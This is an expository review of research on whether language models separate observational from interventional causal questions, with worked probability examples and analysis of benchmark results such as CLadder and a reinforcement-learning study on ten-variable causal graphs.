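# Whether language models distinguish observational from interventional questions when instructed

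## The two questions and what it means to tell them apart

The question "What happens to Y if X?" can mean how likely Y is in the cases where X turns out to hold, or how likely Y would be if somebody made X hold. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low reading is a good reason to expect bad weather, but forcing the needle down doesn't change the weather. The answers to the two questions can differ in size, and sometimes X looks harmful under one meaning and helpful under the other.

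Users of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run into this ambiguity whenever they ask what a tax cut, a drug or a new job would lead to. The easiest remedy is a causal instruction, which is wording in the prompt that tells the model to treat X as something someone does. This instruction could change the quantity the model works out, or only the words around it, and the two results can look much the same to a reader.

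### Observing X and setting X

An observational question asks how likely Y is among cases where X happens to hold. This is the probability of Y given X, written P(Y|X). An interventional question asks how likely Y would be if someone set X from outside, written P(Y|do(X)). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do", called the do-operator, to distinguish the two in notation.

Each variable in a system can be described by a rule that determines it from its direct causes and some chance. Under the standard definition, given in *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026), an intervention sets a variable X from outside by replacing its rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. Researchers usually draw the system as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Setting X deletes the arrows that point into X, an operation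 Pearl calls graph surgery. In the barometer's graph, one arrow runs from air pressure to the reading and another from air pressure to the weather. Setting the needle by hand deletes the arrow from pressure to the reading, so the reading no longer carries information about the weather.

Air pressure is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both X and Y, so they are correlated even where neither affects the other. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, give a less obvious example. In their model, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches also last longer, while aspirin itself shortens headaches. With the values they chose for a plot, duration rises with dose across the whole population but falls with dose within any narrow band of severity. Even if aspirin had no effect, people who took more of it would have longer headaches on average. A randomised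 trial would remove this problem because the dose would not depend on the severity of the headache. P(Y|do(X)) can be read as the result of such a trial.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that the do-operator is not strictly necessary. They say ordinary probability is enough if the analyst writes down one model that covers both the world as observed and the world in which someone assigns the dose. That seems right, but the model must still include the second world, together with assumptions about which rules carry over to it. They dispute the need for special notation, but agree that P(Y|X) alone does not answer the interventional question.

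Pearl arranges causal questions on three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an everyday example of each. The associational question is "What does a symptom tell us about the disease?" The interventional question is "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" The counterfactual question is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?", which asks whether a headache that has already gone would have gone without the aspirin.

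Rung collapse is the error of answering a higher-rung question with reasoning that fits only a lower rung. The term comes from *CausalT5k* (2026), a collection of test problems, which uses it for models that answer yes or no to a counterfactual with no settled answer and support that answer with a plausible story. The same error can occur one rung down, when someone asks what a policy would do and the model describes what usually accompanies it.

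### A policy that looks harmful and protects

Suppose a crisis (Z) has probability 0.1. Governments adopt an emergency policy (X) with probability 0.8 in a crisis and 0.05 otherwise. In a crisis, serious harm (Y) follows with probability 0.6 without the policy and 0.5 with it. Outside a crisis the figures are 0.05 without and 0.02 with. So the policy reduces harm in both situations. Over 20,000 cases, the expected number of harms comes out like this:

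| | In a crisis | Outside a crisis | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments choose, and adopt the policy | 800 of 1,600 | 18 of 900 | 818 of 2,500 (33%) |
| Governments choose, and do not adopt it | 240 of 400 | 855 of 17,100 | 1,095 of 17,500 (6%) |
| Someone imposes the policy everywhere | 1,000 of 2,000 | 360 of 18,000 | 1,360 of 20,000 (6.8%) |
| Someone withholds the policy everywhere | 1,200 of 2,000 | 900 of 18,000 | 2,100 of 20,000 (10.5%) |

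Harm is about five times as common where the policy is in force, and yet imposing the policy cuts harm by about a third. Both calculations average the same two harm rates, 0.5 and 0.02. They differ only in the weights:

P(Y|X) = 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.02 ≈ 0.33

P(Y|do(X)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068

The 0.64 is the share of crises among cases with the policy, P(Z|X). It is high because crises prompt governments to act. The 0.10 is the share of crises overall, P(Z), which is the right weight when the policy is imposed regardless of circumstances.

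Both figures are valid, but for different purposes. An insurer who learns that a government has adopted the policy and wants to price the risk of harm should use 33%. A minister deciding whether to adopt such a policy as a general rule should compare 6.8% with 10.5% instead of using the insurer's figure.

The records alone do not determine P(Y|do(X)). The first two rows of the table could be the same if the policy caused crises instead of responding to them. Imposing the policy would then cause the extra crises too, and P(Y|do(X)) would be 33%.

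Answering counterfactual questions requires still more information. Suppose a government adopted the policy in a crisis and suffered the harm anyway. Given only the example's probabilities, the chance that it would have suffered the harm without the policy could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The figure depends on whether the policy mostly spares governments that would otherwise have suffered or also harms some that would otherwise have escaped.

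### Four things a correct causal answer needs

To get from the minister's question to 6.8%, a model has to identify the question as interventional, identify crises as a cause of both the policy and the harm, calculate the weighted average correctly, and report that number as the answer. In practice, models sometimes complete some of these steps but not others.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, use the question "If 6 were a prime number, would it be divisible by 2?" to separate two steps, first recognizing that the premise has changed and then working out what the change implies. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divide the task into four parts. They score models on naming the variables, drawing the graph, identifying what the question changes, and inferring the outcome.

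Their example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78. Tutoring would have raised the study time to nine hours and the score to 85. A model could understand that the question is about giving this student a tutor but still hold the study time at five hours, and so miss part of the effect. Such intermediate variables seem harder for models to identify. On a set of "what if" questions, GPT-5 scored 92.3 out of 100 at identifying the variable that the question changes and 87.4 at identifying the intermediate one. Qwen3, an open-weight model, scored 87.3 and 72.8.

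A causal instruction directly helps a model only to recognize which question is being asked. "Treat the policy as an intervention" specifies which quantity the user wants, but the model must still work out whether crises prompt the policy or the policy causes crises, and do the arithmetic. The instruction may also help indirectly, because a model that has learned why governments adopt emergency measures might use that information only when the prompt makes it relevant. Most of the hoped-for benefit of causal instructions depends on this indirect effect, which has to be tested by experiment.

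There is good evidence that a model can recognize a question as causal and still often get the analysis wrong. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, gave GPT-5.3 174 causal questions, each with a dataset from a published study or a textbook. The prompt addressed the model as "a meticulous causal inference research assistant", which left little doubt that a causal answer was wanted. The model named the right general research design in 81.0% of cases, but got the whole specification right, including which variables to adjust for, in only 37.9%.

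The most telling failures came on 24 questions about whether home visits by specialists improve children's cognitive scores. The model treated the data as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, whereas the reference solution adjusts for 25 characteristics of the children and their mothers. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The mistake is equivalent to comparing 33% with 6% in the crisis example and calling the difference an effect, and the model made it even though its prompt was causal throughout.

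The 37.9% figure is harsh, though, because the benchmark accepts only one specification per question. In 28 cases, the model chose the right design but gave the quantity the wrong technical label. Its estimates fell within the reference solution's 95% interval 83.3% of the time.

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) tested in *CausalVerify* how much models improve when given the knowledge they lack. Nine models had to commit to a research design for a real paper and then carry it out in code on matching synthetic data. They recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of runs, and in 51.5% when given the reference design and its technical conventions. Knowledge of the design was therefore a large part of what they lacked, but nearly half the runs failed even with it. Some of those failures were programming problems, including answers that hit a length limit, so the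 remaining failure rate is a poor measure of causal calculation. The gain also looks less secure on the two newest problems in the study, where it came entirely from the two Claude models, which are related to the systems that wrote the reference designs.

### What would show that an instruction worked

The natural test is to ask both questions about the same situation and compare the numbers. The two answers should differ when there is confounding and agree when there is none. The interventional answer should also be closer to the true effect than the answer the model gives without the instruction.

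Waldmann and Hagmayer ran the first two of these checks on people. They showed 48 students the same records of 20 chimpanzees, which listed the levels of three invented substances in each animal's blood. Half the students learned that one substance, pixin, raises both sonin and xanthan, which makes pixin a confounder. The others learned that the substances form a chain, in which sonin raises pixin and pixin raises xanthan. The students then estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan, given that sonin was high.

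With the confounder, the students answered 14.79 on average if a researcher had merely found the high sonin, and 9.04 if a researcher had caused it. The correct answers were 16 and 10. With the chain, where the correct answer is 16 either way, they answered 13.67 and 14.04. They therefore distinguished the two questions, but imperfectly. When the intervention lowered sonin in the confounded case, they answered 6.29, which is between the correct answer of 10 and the observational answer of 4. They were also given the causal graph, so the experiment tested recognition and calculation but not whether they could work out the structure.

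The test is much weaker without an unconfounded case. A model might respond to the word "causal" by shrinking whatever association it would otherwise report. In the crisis example, it might move from 33% with the policy and 6% without it to 25% and 8%. This narrows the gap from 27 points to 17, which is closer to the true effect of minus 3.7, but the policy still looks harmful. If governments instead adopt the policy by lottery, in one case out of eight, whether or not there is a crisis, both questions have the same answer, 6.8% with the policy and 10.5% without it. A model that always shrinks the association will then understate a real benefit.

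A number near the truth can also mislead if the observational and interventional answers are close. On the 40 questions in *CausalReasoningBenchmark* that required adjusting for observed variables, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy only 40% of the time, yet its median error was 4.0%, far smaller than on the other quasi-experimental designs. Presumably the naive comparison was not far off in many of those datasets. A test of causal instructions needs cases where answering the wrong question gives a clearly wrong number. It also needs a known effect for comparison, which is a serious obstacle for forecasts about policies that nobody adopts.

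Wording is weaker evidence than any of this, because it is what an instruction can change most easily. "If the government were to impose this policy, the probability of harm would be 33%" is phrased as an answer to the interventional question but gives the observational probability. Conversely, a model might write that the policy "is associated with" a 6.8% risk, which is the correct interventional probability described in observational language.

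A warning that correlation is not causation has a similar weakness, since a model can attach it to any number. If the warning appears just as often in the lottery version as in the original, it does not show whether the model noticed the confounder. Causal caution is more informative, because the model declines to draw a causal conclusion that the evidence does not support and explains why, for instance that crises may be driving both the policy and the harm. That is a correct response when the causal structure is unknown, but when the structure is known, the model should still give the minister a number.

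Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the text reveals little. In a separate set of 100 synthetic scenarios, models wrote 426 analyses that ran without error, and 15.5% of those failed to produce a correct estimate. A simple keyword count of the effect's stated direction matched the true direction for 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones. The keyword count is deliberately crude, and a careful human reader would surely do better, but a reader with only the prose would be relying on roughly the same kind of signal.

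## What theory says an instruction can and cannot do

When a user asks only "What happens to Y if X?", the prompt doesn't specify whether the user wants the observational or the interventional answer. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give a short proof that no model, however capable, can resolve this ambiguity. The prompt therefore needs wording that makes the distinction. Whether such wording is enough depends on what models have learned about causes, which is much more contested.

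### One prompt, two questions

In Gui and Toubia's example, a prompt asks a model to play a customer who sees a product at a given price and decides whether to buy it. If the price just happens to be high, competing products are probably expensive too, and the customer has little reason to switch. But if an experimenter raised only this price, competing products are still cheap. The prompt fits both situations, but the customer should behave differently in each.

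The proof treats a prompting strategy as a rule, s, that turns each question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if it turns two questions, q₁ and q₂, into the same prompt, p, even though their correct answers, a₁ and a₂, differ. The model, f, receives only p, so it gives the same answer, f(p), to both questions. That answer can't equal both a₁ and a₂, so the model gets at least one question wrong. This holds for any f, so a more capable model doesn't help.

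The proof assumes that the model must give one answer. Unless the prompt requires a single probability, the model could avoid the proof's conclusion by giving both figures and labeling them, or by asking the user which one they need.

Adding detail to a prompt doesn't necessarily make it less ambiguous. Gui and Toubia describe a customer who has read an article about sugar and health and now sees Coke at $4.99, with its sugar content and a soda tax listed. An experimenter could have varied the price, the article or the sugar information, each a different interventional question. An instruction to "answer causally" would not specify which one is meant, so a good causal instruction has to name the variable that someone sets.

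Gui and Toubia expect models to read ambiguous prompts observationally, because most of their training data describe the world as people found it. That is plausible, and their simulated shopping experiments support it, but it isn't part of the proof. They illustrate the consequence with a simple equation, Y = βD + U, where Y is purchasing, D is the price, β is the price's causal effect and U is everything else that affects purchasing. Fitting a line to observed prices and purchases gives a slope of

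β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

The extra term disappears only if the price varies independently of everything else. Only someone who knows that the price was random can read the slope as an effect.

For the same reason, they argue, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can't replace clear wording. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an experiment with random Coke prices and fixed Pepsi prices, but never mentions the randomisation. The model may learn the right slope but still treat it as confounded. Or it may learn that prices are independent of everything else, and wrongly apply this to ordinary Pepsi prices.

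The proof shows only that a model cannot succeed when the two prompts are identical, so a causal instruction may not be sufficient. In the crisis example, a model could receive two clearly different prompts and answer 33% to both. It could also give two different numbers and get the interventional one wrong, because the instruction doesn't supply the causal knowledge needed to reach 6.8%. The model has to get that knowledge from the rest of the prompt or from its training.

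### What observation leaves open

The main theoretical reason to doubt that training on text can provide such knowledge is the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung almost never determine the answers on a higher rung, where "almost never" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible causal systems. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of causal models.

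Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a drug that helps people with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. A quarter of the population is resistant. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant people develop. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.

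Collecting more records of the same kind would make the 74% and the 32% more precise but would not bring them closer to 25% and 40%. Recovering the interventional figures requires a causal assumption, a point Bareinboim and colleagues make by quoting the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes-in, no causes-out". For example, an analyst who knows that doctors prescribe on the basis of blood pressure, and that nothing else links the prescription to survival, can recover both figures by reweighting the same records.

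### Are language models causal parrots?

The theorem is about data without causal assumptions, and text is full of them. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the argument that language models cannot learn about interventions because they learn by predicting text that they only observe. For example, a language model can read in an encyclopedia that temperature falls with altitude, and why, whereas a scientist with only measurements of the two from many places would have to try to infer which affects the other.

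They make this precise with a "meta SCM", a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, and they suggest national wealth as the common cause. In a simplified version, three fair coins determine each country's outcomes. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth coin and a chocolate coin both land heads, and has many laureates if the wealth coin and a laureate coin both do. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates. But if someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at a quarter. Someone who has only the figures on chocolate and laureates can't tell whether the interventional answer is a half or a quarter, but a sentence stating that wealth drives both would settle it.

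Zečević and colleagues accept that a model trained on text can give correct interventional answers, but they conjecture that it answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They say they haven't proved this. A proof would require finding the sources of the causal facts in the training data and showing that these facts are the best answers by the training objective, and they consider both close to infeasible.

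Their experiments are only weak evidence for the conjecture. They asked models questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%, but GPT-3 got only 45% right, and two other models of its generation got 50% and 20%. GPT-4 got everything right, though the questions may have been in its training data. It also got all six questions right about invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong". No encyclopedia describes these things, so the model must have applied some general pattern to the facts in the prompt. Six easy questions are limited evidence, but they count against the idea that models only repeat causal facts they have seen.

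The dispute matters less for familiar questions. If thousands of documents report what a drug does in trials, even a model that only repeats causal claims from its training data could answer the interventional question correctly, and a causal instruction could help it retrieve the trial result instead of the raw correlation. Such a model would fail on a policy that nobody has written about, and users often most want help with such cases.

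### Learning about experiments by reading

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Experimental results are still experimental when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. Training text includes scientific papers and other records of interventions, such as programmers' accounts of tracking down a bug. A model might learn from these how to investigate causes, as well as what other people found.

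The first test of this used a small artificial agent in a world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from episode to episode. The agent learned purely by imitating an expert, which intervened on each variable in turn and then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. D never affected E, directly or indirectly, in the training episodes, but it was an important cause of E in the test episodes. During testing, the agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched rules based on correlations.

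Explanations strongly affected what the agents learned. In one experiment, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, a unique shape and a unique texture, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which feature counted. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the unique features no longer belonged to the same object, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations resolved the confounding, much as the sentence about national wealth does in the chocolate example.

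Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. They gave it a text version of the task with four worked examples, in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. The model could experiment and find the answer when the third feature was the relevant one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

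This is good evidence against the claim that passive training can never produce anything causal. It is less helpful to the minister in the crisis example. Both the agent and Chinchilla could intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments showed that the agent needed to intervene rather than just observe. A model answering a policy question in a chat window cannot intervene. It may correctly identify the experiment that would settle the question but still lack the result.

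Models that can run code or change a database can sometimes gain new evidence by intervening. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, show that such an action counts as an intervention on a variable X if the agent alone determines X's value, independently of X's usual causes. They note that rephrasing a prompt to the same model doesn't qualify. By the same logic, telling a model to imagine setting X produces no new evidence about what would follow and can only change how the model uses the information it already has.

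### Can rewarding correct answers teach the difference?

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. Chang and Geng claim that rewarding correct final answers cannot teach a model to distinguish the rungs. Suppose a model writes two reasoning traces, the intermediate text before its final answer. One estimates P(Y|X) and the other estimates P(Y|do(X)), but both end in the same answer. They earn the same reward, so training reinforces both equally.

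Observational and interventional reasoning can indeed give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and this is a real problem. Suppose a policy raises the risk of harm from 6% to 10%, while harm occurs in 33% of the cases where governments adopt it. Both kinds of reasoning lead to "yes" when the question is "Does the policy raise the risk?" If the question asks for the risk under an imposed policy, only interventional reasoning leads to 10%, and the reward favours it. In the original crisis example, a yes-or-no question is enough to separate the two, because the policy looks harmful but actually protects.

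Chang and Geng state that their argument requires associational and interventional reasoning to produce the same output, but then conclude that neither ordinary training on text nor reward for outcomes provides any interventional signal. This doesn't follow, because the two kinds of reasoning can produce different outputs. Their own experiments use *CausalT5K*, whose questions are built so that the associational answer is wrong, so rewarding correct answers would penalise associational reasoning nearly every time. Their experiments don't test the conclusion, because they didn't train a language model and instead measured the correction of a model's reasoning with critiques.

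Their argument about ordinary training has a similar gap. They note that P(Y|X) can be the same whether X causes Y or a hidden variable causes both, and infer that training gives a model no way to tell the two cases apart. But a language model learns to predict text, and the text would differ between the two cases once someone ran an experiment on X and wrote about it.

Chang and Geng also prove a theorem about a case where a hidden confounder drives both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. A learner whose reward depends only on X and Y can't rule out that X causes Y. Their own method, which also examines the learner's causal reasoning, eventually can, but the theorem gives it the results of interventions on X and doesn't give them to the other learner. If that learner could set X itself and observe Y, it too would find that X has no effect. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the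 value of experimental data than for a limit on what reward can teach.

Training on questions where the two answers differ doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. If the associational answer is always wrong, a model can earn rewards by saying the opposite of what the correlation suggests. The training set also needs unconfounded cases, like the version of the crisis example in which governments adopt the policy by lottery, so that this shortcut fails. Some researchers have trained models on questions from each rung, and only such experiments can show whether the skill carries over to new problems.

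### The observational answer may be wrong too

The arguments so far assume that models at least know which variables are associated with each other. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this, and the models did surprisingly poorly. Its 169 tasks draw on ten datasets about the US population, covering subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. In 75 tasks, the model had to give the distribution of one variable given one other, for example whether people have ever used marijuana, by age. In the other 94, it had to give the distribution for people with two to five specified characteristics.

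They measured the models' beliefs in two ways. First, they asked about a single person, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read off the probability the model gave to each possible answer. Second, they asked for the probability directly and let the model choose from a list of ranges. A score of 100 meant the model's figures were as close to the survey's as sampling error allows, and 0 meant they were no better than a crude guess, such as 50% for every yes-or-no question.

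| | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score, asking about a person | 22 | 17 |
| Best average score, asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

These are scores for models with public weights, many of them small. On 63 of the harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better, but still not well. A baseline that ignored the characteristics and gave every group the overall average scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that if this baseline counted as zero, all the models would score close to zero. That comparison is a little harsh, since the baseline is given the true average, which the models have to know. Given web search on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, GPT-4.1 scored 0 on all of them again, though the scale stops at 0 and would hide any improvement below that point.

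The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones know. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the exact scores. Plečko and colleagues point out that causal assumptions without the right observational distribution also leave interventional answers undetermined. Suppose a model understands the crisis example perfectly, follows the causal instruction and knows all the harm rates, but believes that crises occur 30% of the time instead of 10%. Its answer for the imposed policy is then

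0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.164

which is more than twice the correct 6.8%. It would still correctly conclude that the policy reduces harm, because the policy does so both in and out of a crisis.

Plečko and colleagues go further and suggest that poor observational knowledge makes models' interventional knowledge doubtful in general. That seems too strong, because they establish only that accurate interventional knowledge is not guaranteed. A model that has read the result of a randomised trial could give the treatment's effect correctly but be wrong about how common the treatment and the disease are.

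Their results also complicate any test of causal instructions. The best average score on the simpler tasks nearly doubled, from 22 to 41, when the researchers asked for a probability instead of asking about a person. Both methods were meant to elicit the same observational quantity. So if a model's number changes after a causal instruction, the new wording may have changed how the model reports its beliefs rather than which question it answers.

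## Problems in which the causal model is supplied

Researchers can remove most of these difficulties by putting the whole causal system in the prompt, including the graph and every probability, and varying only the question. In the crisis example, they would state how often crises occur, how governments respond to them and how often harm follows. They would then ask for the risk of harm either where a government has adopted the policy or where someone imposes it everywhere.

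A wrong number is then a clue to the mistake that produced it. A model that answers 33% to the question about an imposed policy has probably answered the observational question instead. A model that answers 23% has more likely made a slip, such as reading the harm rate of 0.02 as 0.2. Most studies of this kind report only whether answers were right, which loses some of this information, but their results still help to locate the failures.

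### Small graphs and yes-or-no questions

In 2023, Binz and Schulz adapted Waldmann and Hagmayer's psychology experiments for GPT-3 and found that, unlike people, it handled interventions poorly, according to *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024). Kasetty and colleagues then tested whether six newer models could update the causal graph after an intervention, the part of the task that needs no numbers.

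Their prompts describe causal relations among two or three variables, such as "A causes B", and include an intervention in which someone sets B from outside. The question is then whether A causes a change in B. The answer is no, because the intervention deletes the arrow from A to B. If someone sets A instead, the arrow remains and the answer is yes. A model gets credit only if it also answers correctly about the original graph, so it can't succeed by always answering no.

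With random letters as variable names, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100% on every combination of graph and intervention. GPT-3.5 ranged from 36% to 87%, and LLaMA-2 from 16% to 69%. Kasetty and colleagues also used the names of well-known causes and effects, to test whether models would still answer from a familiar causal link after an intervention had broken it. The GPT models did about as well with those names as with the others.

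So by 2024 the best models could do graph surgery on tiny graphs when the intervention was stated in the prompt. Graph surgery is only one step in calculating a numerical answer, and a model could delete the right arrow but still weight crises by 0.64 instead of 0.10 when calculating the risk of an imposed policy.

CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2023, also supplies numbers. According to *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a program generates questions on all three rungs from causal graphs and words them as short scenarios. The model has to interpret the scenario, identify the type of question, turn it into a formula and calculate the answer. In one scenario, a room goes dark if someone blows out the candle or if the candle has wax, and the candle has no wax. The model must decide whether the room would be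 dark if nobody blew out the candle. Under the stated rule it would not, even if common sense suggests otherwise.

CLadder's answers are yes or no, so a model can get some of them right by reasoning on the wrong rung. The benchmark has also become easy for some recent frontier models, which score close to the maximum, as He, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*. They attribute the high scores partly to the small number of variables. Models may also have seen the questions in training, since they have been public since 2023.

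There is some evidence that models' accuracy depends partly on familiarity with the questions. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) converted CLadder questions into code, changed the code, ran it to get the new answer and put the result back into words. Some changes only added irrelevant facts, while others added a sentence asking the model to assume something that contradicted the question. The best GPT, Llama and Phi models lost about 20% of their accuracy with the contradictory assumptions and less with the irrelevant facts.

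That loss could also come from the extra reasoning step. Xu and colleagues could partly separate these explanations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Changing only the numbers lowered nearly every model's score by about 10%, although the reasoning stayed the same. Three-step problems altered to include contrary assumptions were also harder than original seven-step problems. Neither experiment varies the rung alone, so the losses don't measure confusion between observing and setting, but they are a good reason to prefer freshly generated problems to old CLadder questions.

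### Ten variables and three questions

Lu and colleagues generate such problems at random. Each has ten variables that can be 0 or 1, and the prompt lists every arrow and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The question then takes one of three forms:

- Observational: what is the distribution of v6 if someone observes that v8 is 1?
- Interventional: what is the distribution of v6 if someone sets v8 to 1?
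- Counterfactual: what is the distribution of v3 if someone first observes that v6 is 0 and then sets v8 to 1?

An answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.01 of the true distribution after rounding.

The study tested Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. It then used reinforcement learning to train each size on 8,000 questions from a single rung. The reward depended mostly on the final answer and slightly on the format, but not on the reasoning. The test questions used 200 graphs that didn't appear in training.

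In many of these questions, observing or setting the variable barely changes the distribution being asked about, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt and still be right. Lu and colleagues therefore left them out of their main analysis, which reduced 8,000 test questions per rung to 3,940 observational, 2,098 interventional and 712 counterfactual ones. The table shows accuracy on the remaining questions before and after training on the same rung.

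| Model size | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7% → 26% | 16% → 50% | 4% → 7% |
| 7 billion | 19% → 57% | 51% → 90% | 7% → 14% |
| 32 billion | 59% → 78% | 89% → 97% | 11% → 16% |

Models do worse on observational questions, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder, than on interventional questions, the middle rung. Pearl's rungs rank questions by the knowledge they require, but here the prompt supplies all of that knowledge. The questions still differ in how much calculation they need, and observational questions usually need more.

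The crisis example shows why. For an imposed policy, a model can take the share of crises, 0.10, straight from the prompt. For an observed policy, it must first work backwards from the policy to the likelihood of a crisis:

P(Z|X) = (0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

It can average the harm rates only after that. With ten variables, this backward step can involve many more terms. The low observational scores are therefore not evidence that models misread those questions. Lu and colleagues also point out that interventional questions would become harder than observational ones if they included an observation as well.

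Counterfactual questions require both kinds of work. The model has to infer from the observation which chance factors were at play, then apply those factors to a hypothetical world where someone sets a variable. The standard method is a "twin network", which duplicates every variable for the hypothetical world, with both copies sharing the same chance factors. Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt this in the reasoning they reviewed.

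Putting instructions for a twin network in the prompt made little difference to accuracy after training. These instructions were much more specific than "answer causally", but the models still didn't carry out the method. The models seem to struggle mostly with the probabilities. On 790 counterfactual questions from CLadder with small graphs, where the relevant rule was deterministic, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 99% before any training on causal problems.

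### Where observing and setting give the same answer

An untrained 32-billion-parameter model got 89% of the interventional questions right when the prompt said that someone "intervened" to set a variable. The filter removes questions in which the intervention changes nothing, but it keeps those in which observing and setting the variable lead to the same answer. A model can confuse the two and still get those questions right, so the score may overstate how well it distinguishes them.

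These questions make up at least half of the interventional set. Lu and colleagues classify 1,086 of the 2,098 as small, meaning that at most two variables matter after the intervention deletes its arrows. In a graph this small, the intervention can have an effect only if the question is about the variable being set or about one whose only direct cause is that variable. Neither case involves confounding, so P(Y|X) equals P(Y|do(X)).

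Splitting their results accordingly gives a different picture:

| Model size | Answers always the same (1,086 questions) | Answers can differ (1,012 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 24% → 90% | 8% → 7% |
| 7 billion | 62% → 100% | 40% → 80% |
| 32 billion | 100% → 100% | 78% → 95% |

The smallest model's improvement came entirely from questions that can't test the distinction. The two larger models still did well on the rest, especially after training.

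Even the right-hand column gives too favorable a picture, because the observational and interventional answers can differ there but often don't. The example prompt that Lu and colleagues print has a confounder, v4, which affects v8 directly and v6 through another variable. By the prompt's numbers, the probability that v6 is 0 is 0.514 whether someone observes that v8 is 1 or sets it to 1. The question would pass the filter, because the probability is 0.486 when nobody observes or sets anything, but a model that ignored the difference between observing and setting would still answer it correctly.

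A better filter would keep the interventional questions whose observational answer clearly differs, so that evaluators could count how often a model gives the observational answer by mistake. It would also keep some questions where the two answers agree, for comparison. Neither change would require new graphs.

Confusion may also show up in the reasoning traces. Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini check 80 traces per rung for errors in deriving the answer, rather than in copying or arithmetic. Derivation errors included misused probability rules and false assumptions, such as treating an intervention as an observation. On interventional questions, o4-mini found at least one derivation error in 40% of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces before training and 16% after, compared with 5% both times for the 32-billion-parameter model.

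Cases of confusing intervention with observation weren't counted separately, so these figures are rough upper limits on how often it happened. The largest model can't have confused the two often in that sample unless o4-mini missed it, which is possible because o4-mini agreed with a human check in only 25 of 30 cases. The sample also included questions from very small graphs. Among interventional questions with five or more relevant variables, o4-mini found derivation errors in 29% of the 32-billion-parameter model's traces before training and 33% after. Accuracy on such questions rose from 52% to 86% over the same training, so some of the errors o4-mini found must not have affected the answer or must not have been real errors.

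One printed trace shows how hard it is to attribute a wrong answer to confusing observation with intervention. The 3-billion-parameter model had to give the distribution of v2 after someone sets v8 to 1. Since v2 depends only on v8, the prompt gives the answer directly, a 97% chance that v2 is 0. The model instead started an observational calculation, which Lu and colleagues mark as an error. Done correctly, that calculation would also have given 97%, but the model used an invalid formula, made an arithmetic mistake and ended with probabilities of 0.33 and 0.31, which don't add up to 1.

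### What training on one rung does for another

Training on one type of question improved accuracy on the others. The 32-billion-parameter model trained only on observational questions got 97% of the interventional ones right, the same as the version trained on interventional questions. The 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well. On the 1,012 questions where the observational and interventional answers can differ, observational training raised its accuracy from 40% to 76%, compared with 80% for interventional training.

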